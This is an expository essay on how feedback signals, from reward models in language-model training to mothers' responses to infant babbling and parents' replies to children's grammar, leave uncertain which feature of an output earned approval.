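# How feedback tells a learner which features of its output matter

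## What feedback says about an output and what it leaves open

Feedback is information a learner receives about something it has done. Schoolchildren get it from teachers, infants from their parents and animals from trainers. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions from education research and settles on a broad one, which counts any information relevant to the task, from any source. Much of this information is a verdict on a whole piece of work, and it rarely comes with an explanation of which features of the work led to that verdict.

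Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the Berlin Wall fell. The chatbot correctly answers 1989, but it takes three paragraphs where one line would have been enough, and it ends by thanking the user. The user clicks "good answer". They may have liked the accuracy, the courtesy, the length, which can pass for effort, or some mixture of these. The click is equally consistent with a preference for accuracy and a preference for length, so the learner will get more facts right or write longer answers depending on which feature it credits.

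An output is whatever the learner produces and the teacher responds to, such as a sentence, a movement or an essay. A feature is any property of an output that feedback could be about, such as its accuracy, length, grammar or tone. A teaching signal is anything a teacher does in response to an output, or along with it, that can change what the learner does next. This includes deliberate marking, but also a smile or a pause. Here, feedback directs a learner's attention to a feature, such as accuracy, when it makes the learner's later changes depend on that feature. This sense of attention is unrelated to the "attention layers" in many neural networks, which combine information from different words.

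Credit assignment is the task of working out which part or feature of an output deserves the praise or blame that the whole received. A chess program that loses after forty moves faces it, because the result alone does not single out the bad move. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem in language models, gives a precise version. Take one part of an output, $a$, and some alternative, $a'$, that could have stood in its place. Hold everything before that point the same, and let everything after it unfold under the same rules. The credit due to $a$ is then

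$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{output with } a) - R(\text{output with } a')\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. By analogy, the credit due to the chatbot's courtesy is the rating of the courteous answer minus the rating that a plain answer with the same facts and the same length would have got. That subtraction needs two ratings, and the questioner supplied one. The result also depends on the alternative: courtesy will probably earn more credit against a rude answer than against a merely plain one.

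### One reward for a whole output

The standard way of training a language model on rewards makes the difficulty visible in the algebra. A model writes its answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is this rule for choosing tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine it. Once the answer is complete, a person or a program turns its judgement into a single number, the scalar reward $R(x,y)$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the resulting update, a form of the old REINFORCE algorithm, as

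$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, which training is meant to raise. The last factor is the direction to nudge $\theta$ to make this answer more likely. The baseline $b(x)$ is a reference level, often the reward the model usually gets on the same prompt. The bracket is then positive for an answer that did better than usual, so the update makes that answer more likely, and negative for one that did worse, so the update makes it less likely.

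The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the update becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \sum_{t} \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The bracket is the advantage, the number by which the step raises or lowers each token's probability. It contains no $t$. If the chatbot's answer has 300 tokens, the reward is 1 and the baseline is 0.4, then 0.6 multiplies all 300 terms: the one for "1989", the ones for the two needless paragraphs, and the ones for the thanks at the end.

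Tokens with the same multiplier can still change by different amounts. If the model already gave a token a probability close to one, the gradient is close to zero and that probability hardly changes. These differences come from the probabilities the model already assigned, not from what the questioner liked.

A popular variant, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It also applies a single advantage to every token in an answer. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter texts. Texts have become long, however, with about 500 tokens for an easy maths problem and more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. In a task with dozens of turns, one wrong action at the third turn causes every correct action after it to receive the same penalty. *Each Reward to Its Relevant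 Tokens* (2026) gives a small example in which a model writes a database query that refers to the table "phone" as "telefone". The wrong name makes the query fail, and the ordinary update lowers the probability of every token in it.

Repetition can sort some of this out. Imagine that one number in $\theta$ sets, on a log-odds scale, the chance $p$ that an answer will be long, and write $f = 1$ for a long answer and $f = 0$ for a short one. The gradient for that choice works out as $f - p$. Over many answers the average push on the number is

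$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)(f - p)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}(R, f),$$

the covariance of reward and length, because $f - p$ averages to zero and the baseline drops out. If long and short answers earn the same on average, the pushes cancel and length stays where it was. If long answers earn more, length grows, whatever the reason. A model that gives itself more room may hit on the right fact more often, and then a teacher who cares only about facts will be training it to write at length. In that situation length is a spurious feature: it goes along with approval in the training data but is not what the teacher wants.

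### One label for a pair of outputs

People often find it hard to put a number on an answer and easier to pick the better of two. Developers therefore collect preference labels. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees two answers to the same prompt and chooses one. The usual way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes in its standard form. For answers $A$ and $B$,

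$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and the chance that a rater picks $A$ depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. Equal rewards give a chance of one half, and a gap of 2 in $A$'s favor gives about 88%. Adding ten to every reward leaves these chances the same. A reward model is a second model trained to supply $r$ for new answers. It learns to score the chosen answer in each pair higher than the rejected one, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. Its score can then serve as the $R$ in the update above, so the learner may get one number for a whole answer from a model that also learned from verdicts on whole answers.

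*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the ideal reward as a weighted sum, $r \approx w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_K z_K$. Each $z_k$ measures one feature, such as accuracy, politeness or length, and $w_k$ is how much that feature matters in the case at hand. Suppose answer $A$ is accurate, long and polite, answer $B$ is none of these, and each feature is scored 1 or 0. The gap between their rewards is then $w_{\text{accuracy}} + w_{\text{length}} + w_{\text{politeness}}$. If raters choose $A$ 88% of the time, the three weights must add up to 2. The votes on this pair establish only that sum, so accuracy may account for all of it or none of it.

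Other pairs help separate the features' weights. If two answers are equally accurate and polite but differ in length, a preference between them gives information only about the weight on length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses this by adding the difference in each measured feature to the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each feature its own coefficient. The coefficients are still associations, since a measured feature's coefficient can include the effect of an unmeasured feature correlated with it.

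An ordinary reward model has no such list of features and must find them itself. Wang and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, a single label does not record which feature decided it, so the model relies on patterns from similar cases. Second, if a large share of the preferred answers in the dataset are polite or detailed, the model may give those features more weight even on questions where neither matters. The researchers expect the problem to be worst for features that take work to check. For example, checking whether a proof is correct requires following it, whereas anyone can see how detailed it is.

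The size of a majority can reflect both how much two answers differ and how closely raters looked at them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means that the answers are about equally good. Xing points out that they may differ a great deal in some respect that few raters notice. To allow for this, Xing multiplies the true gap between the answers by a factor $\beta$, for how closely raters look at that pair, and adds a term for habits and defaults. The votes determine only the total, so a small gap that raters examine closely can produce the same data as a large gap that they only glance at.

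In Xing's three-answer example, $A$ is truly the best answer, $B$ the second and $C$ the worst. Raters prefer $A$ to $B$ 60% of the time and $A$ to $C$ 60% of the time, but they prefer $B$ to $C$ 88% of the time, perhaps because $B$'s advantage over $C$ is obvious while $A$'s merits are subtle. The majority is right about every pair, yet with equal numbers of votes on each pair, the rewards that best fit the votes put $B$ above $A$, because $B$'s one lopsided win outweighs $A$'s two narrow ones. More votes of the same kind would not correct this ranking.

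### How many labels it takes

A small invented example illustrates how far repetition can make up for the missing explanation. Suppose an answer can have or lack each of eight features, and a rater approves it if and only if it has one particular feature, which stays the same throughout. The learner does not know which feature this is and starts out treating all eight as equally likely. It can submit answers with any combination of features.

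The learner's best plan is to halve the remaining candidates with each answer it submits. Its first answer has four of the eight features and lacks the other four, so the label rules out four candidates. It splits the remaining four the same way, then the last two, and finds the feature after three labels. No plan can do better on average. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) cites the basic result that identifying an unknown takes, on average, at least as many yes-or-no questions as its entropy in bits, and eight equally likely candidates have an entropy of three bits.

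Now let the rater slip one time in five. After the first label, a perfect rater would have left four candidates at a probability of 0.25 each and the rest at zero. With slips, the favoured four rise only from 0.125 to 0.2 each, and the others drop to 0.05 and stay in the running. The most that such a label can carry is $1 - H(0.2)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

measures the uncertainty that the slips add. $H(0.2)$ is about 0.72, which leaves about 0.28 bit. Three bits at 0.28 bit per label comes to 10.8, so the learner needs about eleven labels on average where three would have done.

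*An Efficient Noisy Binary Search in Graphs via Median Approximation* (2020) gives the same ratio, $\log n / (1 - H(p))$, as the approximate number of unreliable answers needed to search among $n$ items, and *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound of that form for noisy binary search. Both results concern large $n$, so eleven is only a rough guide for eight features, and a learner will probably need more answers to be nearly certain.

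Eleven labels is still an optimistic estimate because it assumes that the learner can mix features freely. Suppose that accuracy and length are the last two candidates and that nine answers in ten have both or neither. Labels on those answers are equally likely whether the rater cares about accuracy or length, so only labels on the remaining answers, which are short and right or long and wrong, help distinguish the two. If the rater makes a mistake one time in five, getting this last bit of information takes about 36 labels, compared with fewer than four if every label were on an answer with just one of the two features. Until then, a learner that favors length gets nearly as much approval as one that favors accuracy.

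A teacher who writes "good, because it is accurate" supplies all three bits needed to identify one of eight features, so the overlap between accuracy and length makes no difference. Even if the remark named the wrong feature one time in five, with the errors spread evenly over the other seven, it would still carry about 1.7 bits, roughly six times as much as a yes or no that was wrong equally often.

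### Four ways to narrow the choice

Feedback can narrow down which feature of an output matters by naming that feature. The feedback's timing, its position in the output, and a corrected version to compare with the original can also help, but each leaves something different uncertain.

Borges and colleagues distinguish the timing of a feedback signal from its content. If a piano teacher nods just after the fifth bar, the nod is more likely to be about the fifth bar than about the first. Timing therefore helps the student tell which act the feedback is about. It helps much less in separating the features of a single act, since the student played the bar's notes, rhythm and loudness at the same moment. When an output arrives all at once, timing cannot distinguish its parts, because a click on a finished page, for example, comes after every sentence on it.

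A teacher can show where a problem is if the output persists and the teacher can point to part of it. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a survey of feedback for text-writing systems, illustrates the options with a Portuguese sentence that means "the best food in the world is Portuguese" and a machine translation that reads "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". A score of 0.7 doesn't show the learner where the problem is among the eight words. Marking the span "worst" (a span is a stretch of text within a longer output) narrows the eight words to one, though the learner could still think the word was marked for being too blunt. Features such as length and overall tone don't belong to any particular span, so marking a span is a poor way to point them out.

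A corrected version replaces "worst" with "best" and "are" with "is". The learner can compare the two sentences and ignore everything that stayed the same. Unlike a mark, the correction also shows what would have been right. A correction that changes only one feature isolates it, but if the teacher rewrites the whole sentence to make it accurate, shorter and more polite, the learner cannot tell which of those changes mattered, as with the chatbot's answer. The learner also has to recognise the second sentence as a correction rather than an alternative wording.

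A written comment can name any feature of an output, including an omission. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a summary that leaves out half of its source, with the comment "Misses the ethical concerns." No word in the summary is wrong, so there is no obvious place to put a mark. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how training methods can convert such comments into a separate advantage for each token of a language model's output. But comments are harder to use than marks, because the teacher has to know what prompted the approval, which people do not always know, and the learner has to connect the word "accurate" with the right property of its own output. Teachers can also combine the two methods. Professional translators who follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics mark the span and name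 the type of error, so "worst" is marked and labeled as a major accuracy error.

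## Mothers' responses to infants' babbling

Infants do not yet understand words, so a mother cannot tell her child which feature of a babbled sound was good. If her response helps the child find this out, it must do so through its timing and what she does. Researchers can test this by asking mothers to change their responses and listening for changes in the babbling, which sometimes appear within minutes.

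Infants make sounds from birth, often with nobody listening. Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe (2022), in *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, describe the earliest speech-like sounds, called protophones, as squeals, growls and vowel-like noises. They put the start of canonical babbling at about six months. A canonical syllable, such as "ba", moves between consonant and vowel about as quickly as an adult's would, while less mature syllables make this transition more slowly. A mother who smiles at "ba" could be responding to any of several features, including its loudness, pitch, consonant, vowel and speed of transition.

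### Smiles and touches without words

In 2003 Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West published an experiment with 8-month-olds and their mothers. According to Lee Dye's news column in the KSL archive, there were 30 mothers in two groups of 15. Each mother and infant spent half an hour getting used to a playroom at Indiana University, then returned the next day for three ten-minute periods. In the first and third periods, all the mothers played as they would at home. In the second, the mothers in one group smiled, moved closer and touched their infants when they vocalised, but did not speak. The mothers in the other group did the same when Goldstein cued them, regardless of what sounds their infants were making. None of the mothers knew the purpose of the experiment until it was over.

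Sturdy and Nicoladis (2017), in *How Much of Language Acquisition Does Operant Conditioning Explain?*, call the second group "yoked". Infants in both groups got similar attention, but only the first group got contingent responses, which follow the learner's act promptly and because of it. The comparison is needed because a smiling mother might excite an infant into babbling more regardless of when she smiled.

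The infants who received contingent responses vocalised more, and their sounds became more like speech. Their vowels were closer to those in adult words, and their simple syllables had the acoustic properties of mature ones. These changes persisted after the second period ended. The other infants' vocalisations stayed much the same. Sturdy and Nicoladis call the results striking, but each group had only 15 infants. With groups that small, a difference between two averages would have to reach about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be significant in an ordinary t-test. Experiments of this size can reliably detect only large effects, and those that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

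The mothers said nothing, so the infants cannot have improved by copying them. It is less clear which feature of the infants' sounds prompted the smiles. Dye's column describes responses to "speech-like" sounds, whereas Sturdy and Nicoladis describe responses to vocalisations in general. The two accounts may agree, since researchers often call all protophones "speech-like" to distinguish them from cries. But if the mothers responded to all protophones alike, they smiled at immature sounds just as they did at mature ones.

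That would be a problem for the simplest explanation, which is that the smiles rewarded better sounds. Write $f = 1$ for a mature sound and $f = 0$ for an immature one, and $R = 1$ if the mother responds and $R = 0$ if she doesn't. Suppose a share $p$ of the infant's sounds are mature, and the mother responds to a fraction $q_1$ of those and a fraction $q_0$ of the rest. The covariance that drives simple reward learning is then

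$$\mathrm{Cov}(R, f) = p(1-p)(q_1 - q_0).$$

If a mother responds to every sound, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both 1 and the covariance is zero. A simple reward learner would vocalise more, because she smiles only when it makes a sound, but it would have no reason to improve the sounds it makes.

The infants did vocalise better, so something else probably caused the improvement. The mothers may have unintentionally smiled more warmly at the better sounds, which would mean the reward did depend on quality. Or infants who discover that they have a partner may switch to a more conversational way of vocalising, using sounds they could already make. The change persisted in the third period, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the mothers were then free to respond as they liked.

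Cowbirds, which inspired the experiment, are a simpler case. Female brown-headed cowbirds can't sing, so young males can't learn a song by copying them. Sturdy and Nicoladis describe earlier research in which females made a quick movement of one wing after certain songs. When researchers later played different songs to females, the songs that had earned wing strokes led to more mating displays. Only some songs earn a wing stroke, so $q_1$ is larger than $q_0$, and a male that repeats whatever earns one will end up with songs that females prefer. He still doesn't learn which notes or rhythms earned it.

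### Replies that contain a pattern

A mother who answers in speech can give her infant more information. Goldstein and Schwade (2008), in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning*, asked mothers of 9.5-month-olds to make particular kinds of sounds. As Terrace and colleagues describe the experiment, some mothers said a clear, resonant vowel after the infant babbled, and others said a word that alternated consonants and vowels. Infants in the comparison groups heard the mothers' speech at times unrelated to their own babbling.

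Infants who heard vowels in reply began to produce more resonant vowels, and those who heard words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Infants whose mothers' speech was not timed to their babbling adopted neither pattern.

These comparisons separate the effect of a reply's timing from the effect of its content, which the 2003 experiment could not do. Both contingent groups got prompt replies, but their babbling changed in different directions depending on what the mother said, so promptness alone can't explain the changes. Hearing the speech wasn't enough either, because it had no such effect when the timing was wrong.

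Goldstein and Schwade also report that the infants' new sounds shared the phonological form of the mothers' speech (how a syllable or word is built) but not its phonetic content (the particular consonants and vowels). To take an invented example, a mother might reply "dada" and her infant might then say "baba", which has the same alternation of consonant and vowel but a different consonant. If the infant had said "dada", it might only have copied the mother's sound. The different consonant shows that the feedback affected a more general pattern, which the infant can use in words it hasn't heard yet.

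In the mechanism they propose, the infant tries out a variety of sounds, and a reply straight after one of them singles out that sound, through its timing, as the one the reply is about. The reply also contains adult speech, which the infant can compare with its own sound. If the mother's words vary from one reply to the next, the consonants and vowels change but the way they alternate stays the same, so the infant can pick up that pattern. A grant summary for Goldstein's laboratory on Grantome presents the same idea as a hypothesis, namely that contingent replies help infants learn the statistical patterns of their language.

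The timing of a mother's reply could help an infant tell which sound prompted it. In one laboratory study of 5- and 6-month-olds, described below, infants vocalised about five times a minute, or once every 12 seconds on average. A reply within a second is usually much closer to the sound that prompted it than to the one before. A reply at a random moment will often come many seconds after the last sound, or just before the next one.

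Laing and Bergelson (2020), in *From babble to words*, doubt that infants ignore the particular sounds in their mothers' words. Goldstein and Schwade had checked whether the sounds in an infant's babbling matched those in the word its mother had just said. Laing and Bergelson point out that infants of this age rarely produce sounds such as "f", and that they don't reliably distinguish "b" from "p" in their own speech until almost a year later. An infant who hears "ball" and says "pa" may be matching the word as well as it can, but a strict comparison would count this as a mismatch.

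Laing and Bergelson analysed home recordings of 44 infants aged 10 or 11 months. They asked whether each babbled consonant matched a prominent word that a caregiver had said in the previous 15 seconds, counting "b" and "p" as the same consonant. Twenty-four of the infants had a stable consonant, generally one that the infant produced at least 50 times in half an hour. Infants with and without a stable consonant both matched their caregivers' speech, although Laing and Bergelson had expected only those with one to do so. The infants with stable consonants also matched the names of objects they were attending to.

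So infants probably do pick up particular sounds from their mothers, within the limits of what they can pronounce. The recordings are weaker evidence for this than an experiment would be, because a mother who has just heard "ba" may say "ball", and an infant who then keeps saying "ba" will seem to be matching her. The two findings are also compatible, since an infant could adopt a syllable pattern from its mother's speech and still favour the consonant it has just heard.

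Researchers also disagree somewhat about how much the infants in the 2008 study learned. Goldstein and Schwade say the infants learned new vocal forms. Terrace and colleagues think the infants probably made these sounds already, and that the mothers' replies made some of them more frequent. If so, the replies influenced which existing sounds the infants chose. That is a smaller achievement than learning to make new sounds, but the replies would still have directed the infants to a feature of their babbling.

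### Which sounds caregivers answer

In both experiments, the researchers told the mothers when to respond. Parents at home decide for themselves, and their choices add information if they treat some sounds differently from others.

Parents seem to time their replies to speech-like sounds and cries differently from the first months of an infant's life. For *The Origin of Protoconversation*, Yoo, Bowman and Oller (2018) made all-day home recordings of 12 infants at up to three ages between birth and three months, and selected stretches with a lot of vocalising or crying. Parents began 71% of their spoken replies to protophones (early speech-like sounds) after the sound had ended, usually within a second, but began 66% of their replies to cries before the cry had ended. Because longer sounds leave more room for overlap, the researchers included the length of each sound in their statistical model.

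In the first month of life, parents replied to 17% of their infants' cries and 15% of protophones, or speech-like sounds. They did not reply to protophones more often until three months, when they replied to 21% of protophones and 15% of cries. But the form of their replies differed from birth, as they took turns with protophones and talked over cries.

By nine months, the quality of a sound also affects how mothers respond. Rachel Albert, Jennifer Schwade and Michael Goldstein recorded and recombined the vocalisations of 40 nine-month-olds to test how mothers reacted to different sounds and actions, and found that more mature babbling drew more responses, according to Language Magazine. The review in *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary* describes the result as a loop, in which adults are more likely to answer speech-like sounds and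 infants are more likely to produce another speech-like sound after an answer. In the notation above, $q_1$ is larger than $q_0$, so even a learner that only repeats what gets a response would gradually produce more speech-like sounds.

It is hard to measure by observation alone how a parent's response affects an infant's vocalizations. Takahashi, Fenley and Ghazanfar (2016), in *Early development of turn-taking with parents shapes vocal acoustics*, recorded ten infant marmoset monkeys that could hear a parent but not see it. The infants' calls were longer and more adult-like in the five seconds after a parent's call than in the five seconds before. But the maturity of the infants' calls also rose and fell about every ten seconds, and the parents tended to call when maturity was already rising. Some of the improvement would therefore appear even if the parent's call had no effect. Observational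 studies of human mothers and infants could have the same problem, which is a good reason to give more weight to experiments that controlled the timing of mothers' responses.

### Speech meant for the child

Most of the speech around an infant isn't a response to anything it has done, and much of it is addressed to other people. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* cites an estimate that 11-month-olds hear about 300 utterances an hour from parents speaking to them and overhear another 500. An infant looking for replies would benefit from ignoring the speech it overhears.

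Infant-directed speech, or baby talk, makes this easier. It has a higher and more variable pitch than ordinary speech, with smoother intonation and longer syllables. The coders in Yoo and colleagues' study agreed closely on which utterances were infant-directed, though they could also use the meaning of the words. An infant has only the sound of the voice, but that may be enough to recognise that somebody is talking to it. This cue is separate from timing, since a mother can use this voice when her infant has been silent.

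Some of these features are probably just signs of affection. In 2002 Denis Burnham and colleagues compared how mothers spoke to their infants, their pets and other adults. The mothers raised their pitch and sounded more affectionate with infants and pets. They exaggerated their vowels only with infants, which made "ee", "ah" and "oo" more distinct. This suggests that mothers adjust their speech for a listener who might learn to talk.

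Mothers' exaggerated speech to infants may not be clearer than their speech to adults. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues found in 1997 that mothers speaking English, Russian and Swedish stretched their vowels for infants. But in 2015, Andrew Martin and colleagues compared many more pairs of sounds in Japanese and found that mothers spoke slightly less clearly to infants than to adults. Both findings can be right, because the average "ee" can move further from the average "ah" while individual examples vary so much that the two sounds overlap more. If so, the exaggeration may be more useful for showing infants that speech is meant for them than for giving them clear examples of sounds.

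Feedback from infants also influences how their mothers talk. *Look Who's Talking NOW!* describes an experiment in which mothers of 4-month-olds watched their infants on a screen from another room and spoke to them. The infants couldn't hear their mothers. In one condition, an experimenter out of view entertained the infant whenever the mother used baby talk, and in the other, whenever she used her normal voice. The mothers adjusted their speech toward whichever style seemed to make the infant happy.

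Elmlinger, Schwade and Goldstein (2019), in *The ecology of prelinguistic vocal learning*, found that parents also used shorter utterances and a smaller range of words when they were responding to babbling than when they weren't. A reply therefore gives the infant both feedback on its last sound and simple language to learn from. Because the children of responsive parents get both better timing and easier speech, it is difficult to say why they do well. Goldstein and Schwade's experiment helps separate the two, since infants in the comparison groups heard similar speech at the wrong times.

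Terrace and colleagues describe a related experiment in which 9-month-olds from English-speaking homes had 12 sessions of Mandarin. Infants who met Mandarin speakers in person kept the ability to hear distinctions between Mandarin sounds, but those who got video or audio recordings of the same speakers did not. A recording can't respond to the infant, but it also differs from a visitor in other ways, such as being unable to hand over a toy.

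### Reward or pattern learning

Sturdy and Nicoladis think researchers have been too quick to propose special mechanisms for learning language. They argue that operant conditioning, in which an act becomes more frequent because a reward follows it, should be the first explanation to test. Arguments against it have usually concerned grammar, where parents' feedback is patchy, so they have little bearing on babbling. Sturdy and Nicoladis read the 2003 experiment as plain operant conditioning, with the mother's smile serving as a reward, as food would.

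Infants learn that their voices have effects. Newswise's *Babies learn power of voice through experimentation* describes a Cornell study in which an adult played with infants for a minute and then kept a blank face for two minutes. The 2-month-olds babbled as before, but the 5-month-olds produced a burst of babbling and then gave up. Psychologists call this an extinction burst and take it as evidence that the infant had expected a response.

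The responder can also be an object. The Sector's *Responding to babble helps to drive baby language learning* reports a study of more than 60 infants aged 7 and 8 months, who spent ten minutes with a stranger or a remote-controlled car. For some infants, the car rolled forward and emitted a vowel when they babbled. For others, it did so at times unrelated to their babbling. When the responses stopped, all the groups became more vocal, with the largest increase among infants who had played with the responsive car.

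Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, tested a toy monkey that repeated whatever the infant said. Thirty infants aged 5 to 6 months spent about three minutes with it, and their rate of vocalising rose by around 5% every 15 seconds, which compounds to roughly 60% over the session. The evidence is fragile because the rise was no longer significant when the researchers left out the first 15 seconds, there was no comparison group with an unresponsive monkey, and 25 other infants were excluded, nearly all for fussing or crying. The researchers found no clear extinction burst (a temporary increase in vocalising) when the toy went quiet. They counted sounds without grading them, so the result is about how much infants vocalise, not which features of their sounds they change.

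Reward explains the amount of babbling well, but it explains the 2008 result less well. Infants in the vowel group and the word group both got prompt replies to whatever they babbled, yet their babbling changed in different ways. A defender of operant conditioning could answer that infants enjoy a reply more when it resembles what they just said. A mother who always replied with a vowel would then be rewarding vowels more than syllables, and the infant wouldn't need to extract any pattern.

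Some evidence supports the idea that imitation is rewarding. Pelaez and colleagues (2011; abstract on Behaviorist Book Club) asked mothers to imitate the sounds of 11 infants at high risk of developmental delay, and ten of the infants showed a reinforcement effect. Hirsh, Stockwell and Walker repeated the experiment with three infants and two caregivers for each in *The Effects of Contingent Caregiver Imitation of Infant Vocalizations* (2014), and the results differed from infant to infant. Neither experiment compared imitation with an equally prompt reply that didn't match the infant's sound. That comparison would test the operant explanation directly. Without it, pattern learning remains the more natural reading of the 2008 data, though not the only one.

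Responses could also help by keeping infants practising. *Maternal behavior influences vocal practice and learning processes*, a 2025 study of greater sac-winged bats, whose pups babble, found that mothers' behaviour increased the amount of babbling. It found no direct link between mothers' feedback and the number of syllable types a pup acquired, although pups with longer bouts of babbling tended to acquire more. Such practice could plausibly contribute to human speech over months, but it is less likely to explain changes within a single ten-minute period.

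The infants in these experiments may get replies more often than is typical. Yoo and colleagues found that parents at home answered between 10% and 21% of protophones, whereas mothers answer more than half in most laboratory studies, where they are in the room and know they are supposed to interact. The infants in the home study were also younger than those in the babbling experiments. Infants at home probably get useful replies, but far fewer per hour than infants in a playroom.

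How parents talk to infants also differs between cultures. Sturdy and Nicoladis cite research in Western Samoa, where parents did not simplify their speech for young children, and in other societies where parents don't address children directly until they begin to speak. Typically developing children in all of these places learn to talk, so baby talk and spoken replies to babbling can't be necessary for language. This is weaker evidence against a need for contingent responses in general. The mothers in the 2003 experiment didn't speak either, and a parent who never talks to an infant may still smile at it or pick it up when it makes a sound.

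Replies might speed up learning even where they aren't necessary. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond*, a 2024 review, describes a trial in which researchers taught parents of 12-month-olds to notice what the child was interested in and talk about it. In poorer families, children of trained parents gained vocabulary faster. But the training was about matching words to a child's interests, so the trial is stronger evidence for responsive talk in general than for the idea that infants find phonological patterns in replies to their babbling.

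## Parents' replies to children's ungrammatical sentences

Parents usually understand their two-year-olds, even when their grammar is wrong. A father who hears "he goed home" knows that "goed" should be "went", but parents seldom point out such errors because they are in the middle of a conversation. Researchers have disagreed since 1970 about whether children can still work out from their parents' replies which sentences were ungrammatical.

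### Approval for true sentences

The dispute goes back to Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon, who studied transcripts of three American children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents at home. They picked out the children's sentences that a parent explicitly approved of, for instance by saying "That's right", and those that a parent disapproved of. If parents rewarded good grammar, the approved sentences should have been grammatical more often than the disapproved ones. Brown and Hanlon found no sign of this.

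Their examples suggest that the parents were responding to whether a sentence was true rather than whether it was grammatical. Eve said of her mother, "He a girl", and her mother answered, "That's right". The pronoun is wrong and the verb is missing, but her mother was female. Eve's "Her curl my hair" also won approval, since her mother was curling her hair at the time. Sarah's "There's the animal farmhouse" was grammatical, but her parent rejected it because the building was a lighthouse. Adam correctly formed a sentence about Walt Disney being on television on Tuesday, but his mother disagreed because the programme was on another day.

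The covariance formula for babbling also applies here, with $f$ standing for grammaticality and $q_1$ and $q_0$ for the shares of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that earn approval. Brown and Hanlon found no detectable difference between $q_1$ and $q_0$, so approval would not make a simple reward learner more grammatical. If $f$ stands for truth instead, $q_1$ is much larger than $q_0$. Brown and Hanlon noted the paradox that this training usually produces adults who speak very grammatically but are not especially truthful.

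They also checked whether parents gave sensible answers less often when children's questions were ungrammatical, since being understood could itself reward children for forming questions correctly. Parents answered grammatical and ungrammatical questions sensibly about equally often.

These replies don't make the parents bad teachers. Eve's mother wanted to know what Eve thought and to tell her whether it was true, and "That's right" served that purpose. It misleads only a learner who takes it as a judgment of the sentence's grammar.

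### The argument from missing corrections

In linguistics, negative evidence is information about which sentences are not part of the language. Many linguists believed Brown and Hanlon had shown that children get none, and used this as a premise in an argument about what children must know from birth.

The argument starts from errors in which a child applies a rule too broadly. A child who says "goed" has applied the regular past-tense ending to a verb that doesn't take it. Hearing "went" doesn't show the child that "goed" is wrong, because a verb can have two past tenses, as "dream" has "dreamed" and "dreamt". Every correct sentence the child hears is consistent with a language that allows both "went" and "goed". Yet children stop saying "goed". According to the argument, if nobody tells them it is wrong, something inside them must rule it out.

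*What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives the textbook example of a related argument, the poverty of the stimulus. This argument holds that children know things about their language that they could not have learned from what they hear. A child who hears "The boy will win" and "Will the boy win?" might infer that a question moves the auxiliary verb, such as "will" or "can", to the front. But "The boy who can swim will win" has two auxiliaries, and moving the wrong one gives "Can the boy who swim will win?" Defenders of the argument say that children avoid this mistake without evidence against it, and conclude that part of grammar is innate.

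A 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold seemed to support the argument mathematically. A family of toy languages illustrates it. The first language contains only the sentence *a*, the second contains *a* and *aa*, the third adds *aaa*, and so on. One further language contains every such string. A learner hears sentences from one of these languages and may revise its guess about which language it is after each sentence. It succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right language.

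Suppose a learner can do this for every finite language in the family. A speaker can then repeat *a* until the learner guesses the first language, add *aa* until it guesses the second, and so on forever. The learner will hear every string, so the speaker is using the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess. No learner can therefore succeed on the whole family. A learner can succeed if a helper also says which strings are not sentences, because it can assume the infinite language until the helper rejects a string.

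In 2010 the behaviourist Ted Schoneberger objected that later authors had credited both works with claims they never made. In his reading, Brown and Hanlon did not claim to have shown that parents fail to reinforce grammatical speech or that they give no corrective feedback, and Gold did not claim to have proved that a child cannot learn a language from its environment without such feedback. The objection is fair at least as a point about the evidence, because Brown and Hanlon counted explicit approval and sensible answers. If Eve's mother had replied, "Yes, she's a girl", she would have approved of the sentence and corrected it at the same time, but a count of approvals would include only the approval.

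Gold's theorem also uses a strict standard for learning, because the learner must succeed on every language in the family, whatever order the speaker presents the sentences in. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2016) discusses learners who assume that they hear a representative sample of grammatical sentences. For such a learner, never hearing a form is evidence that it is ungrammatical.

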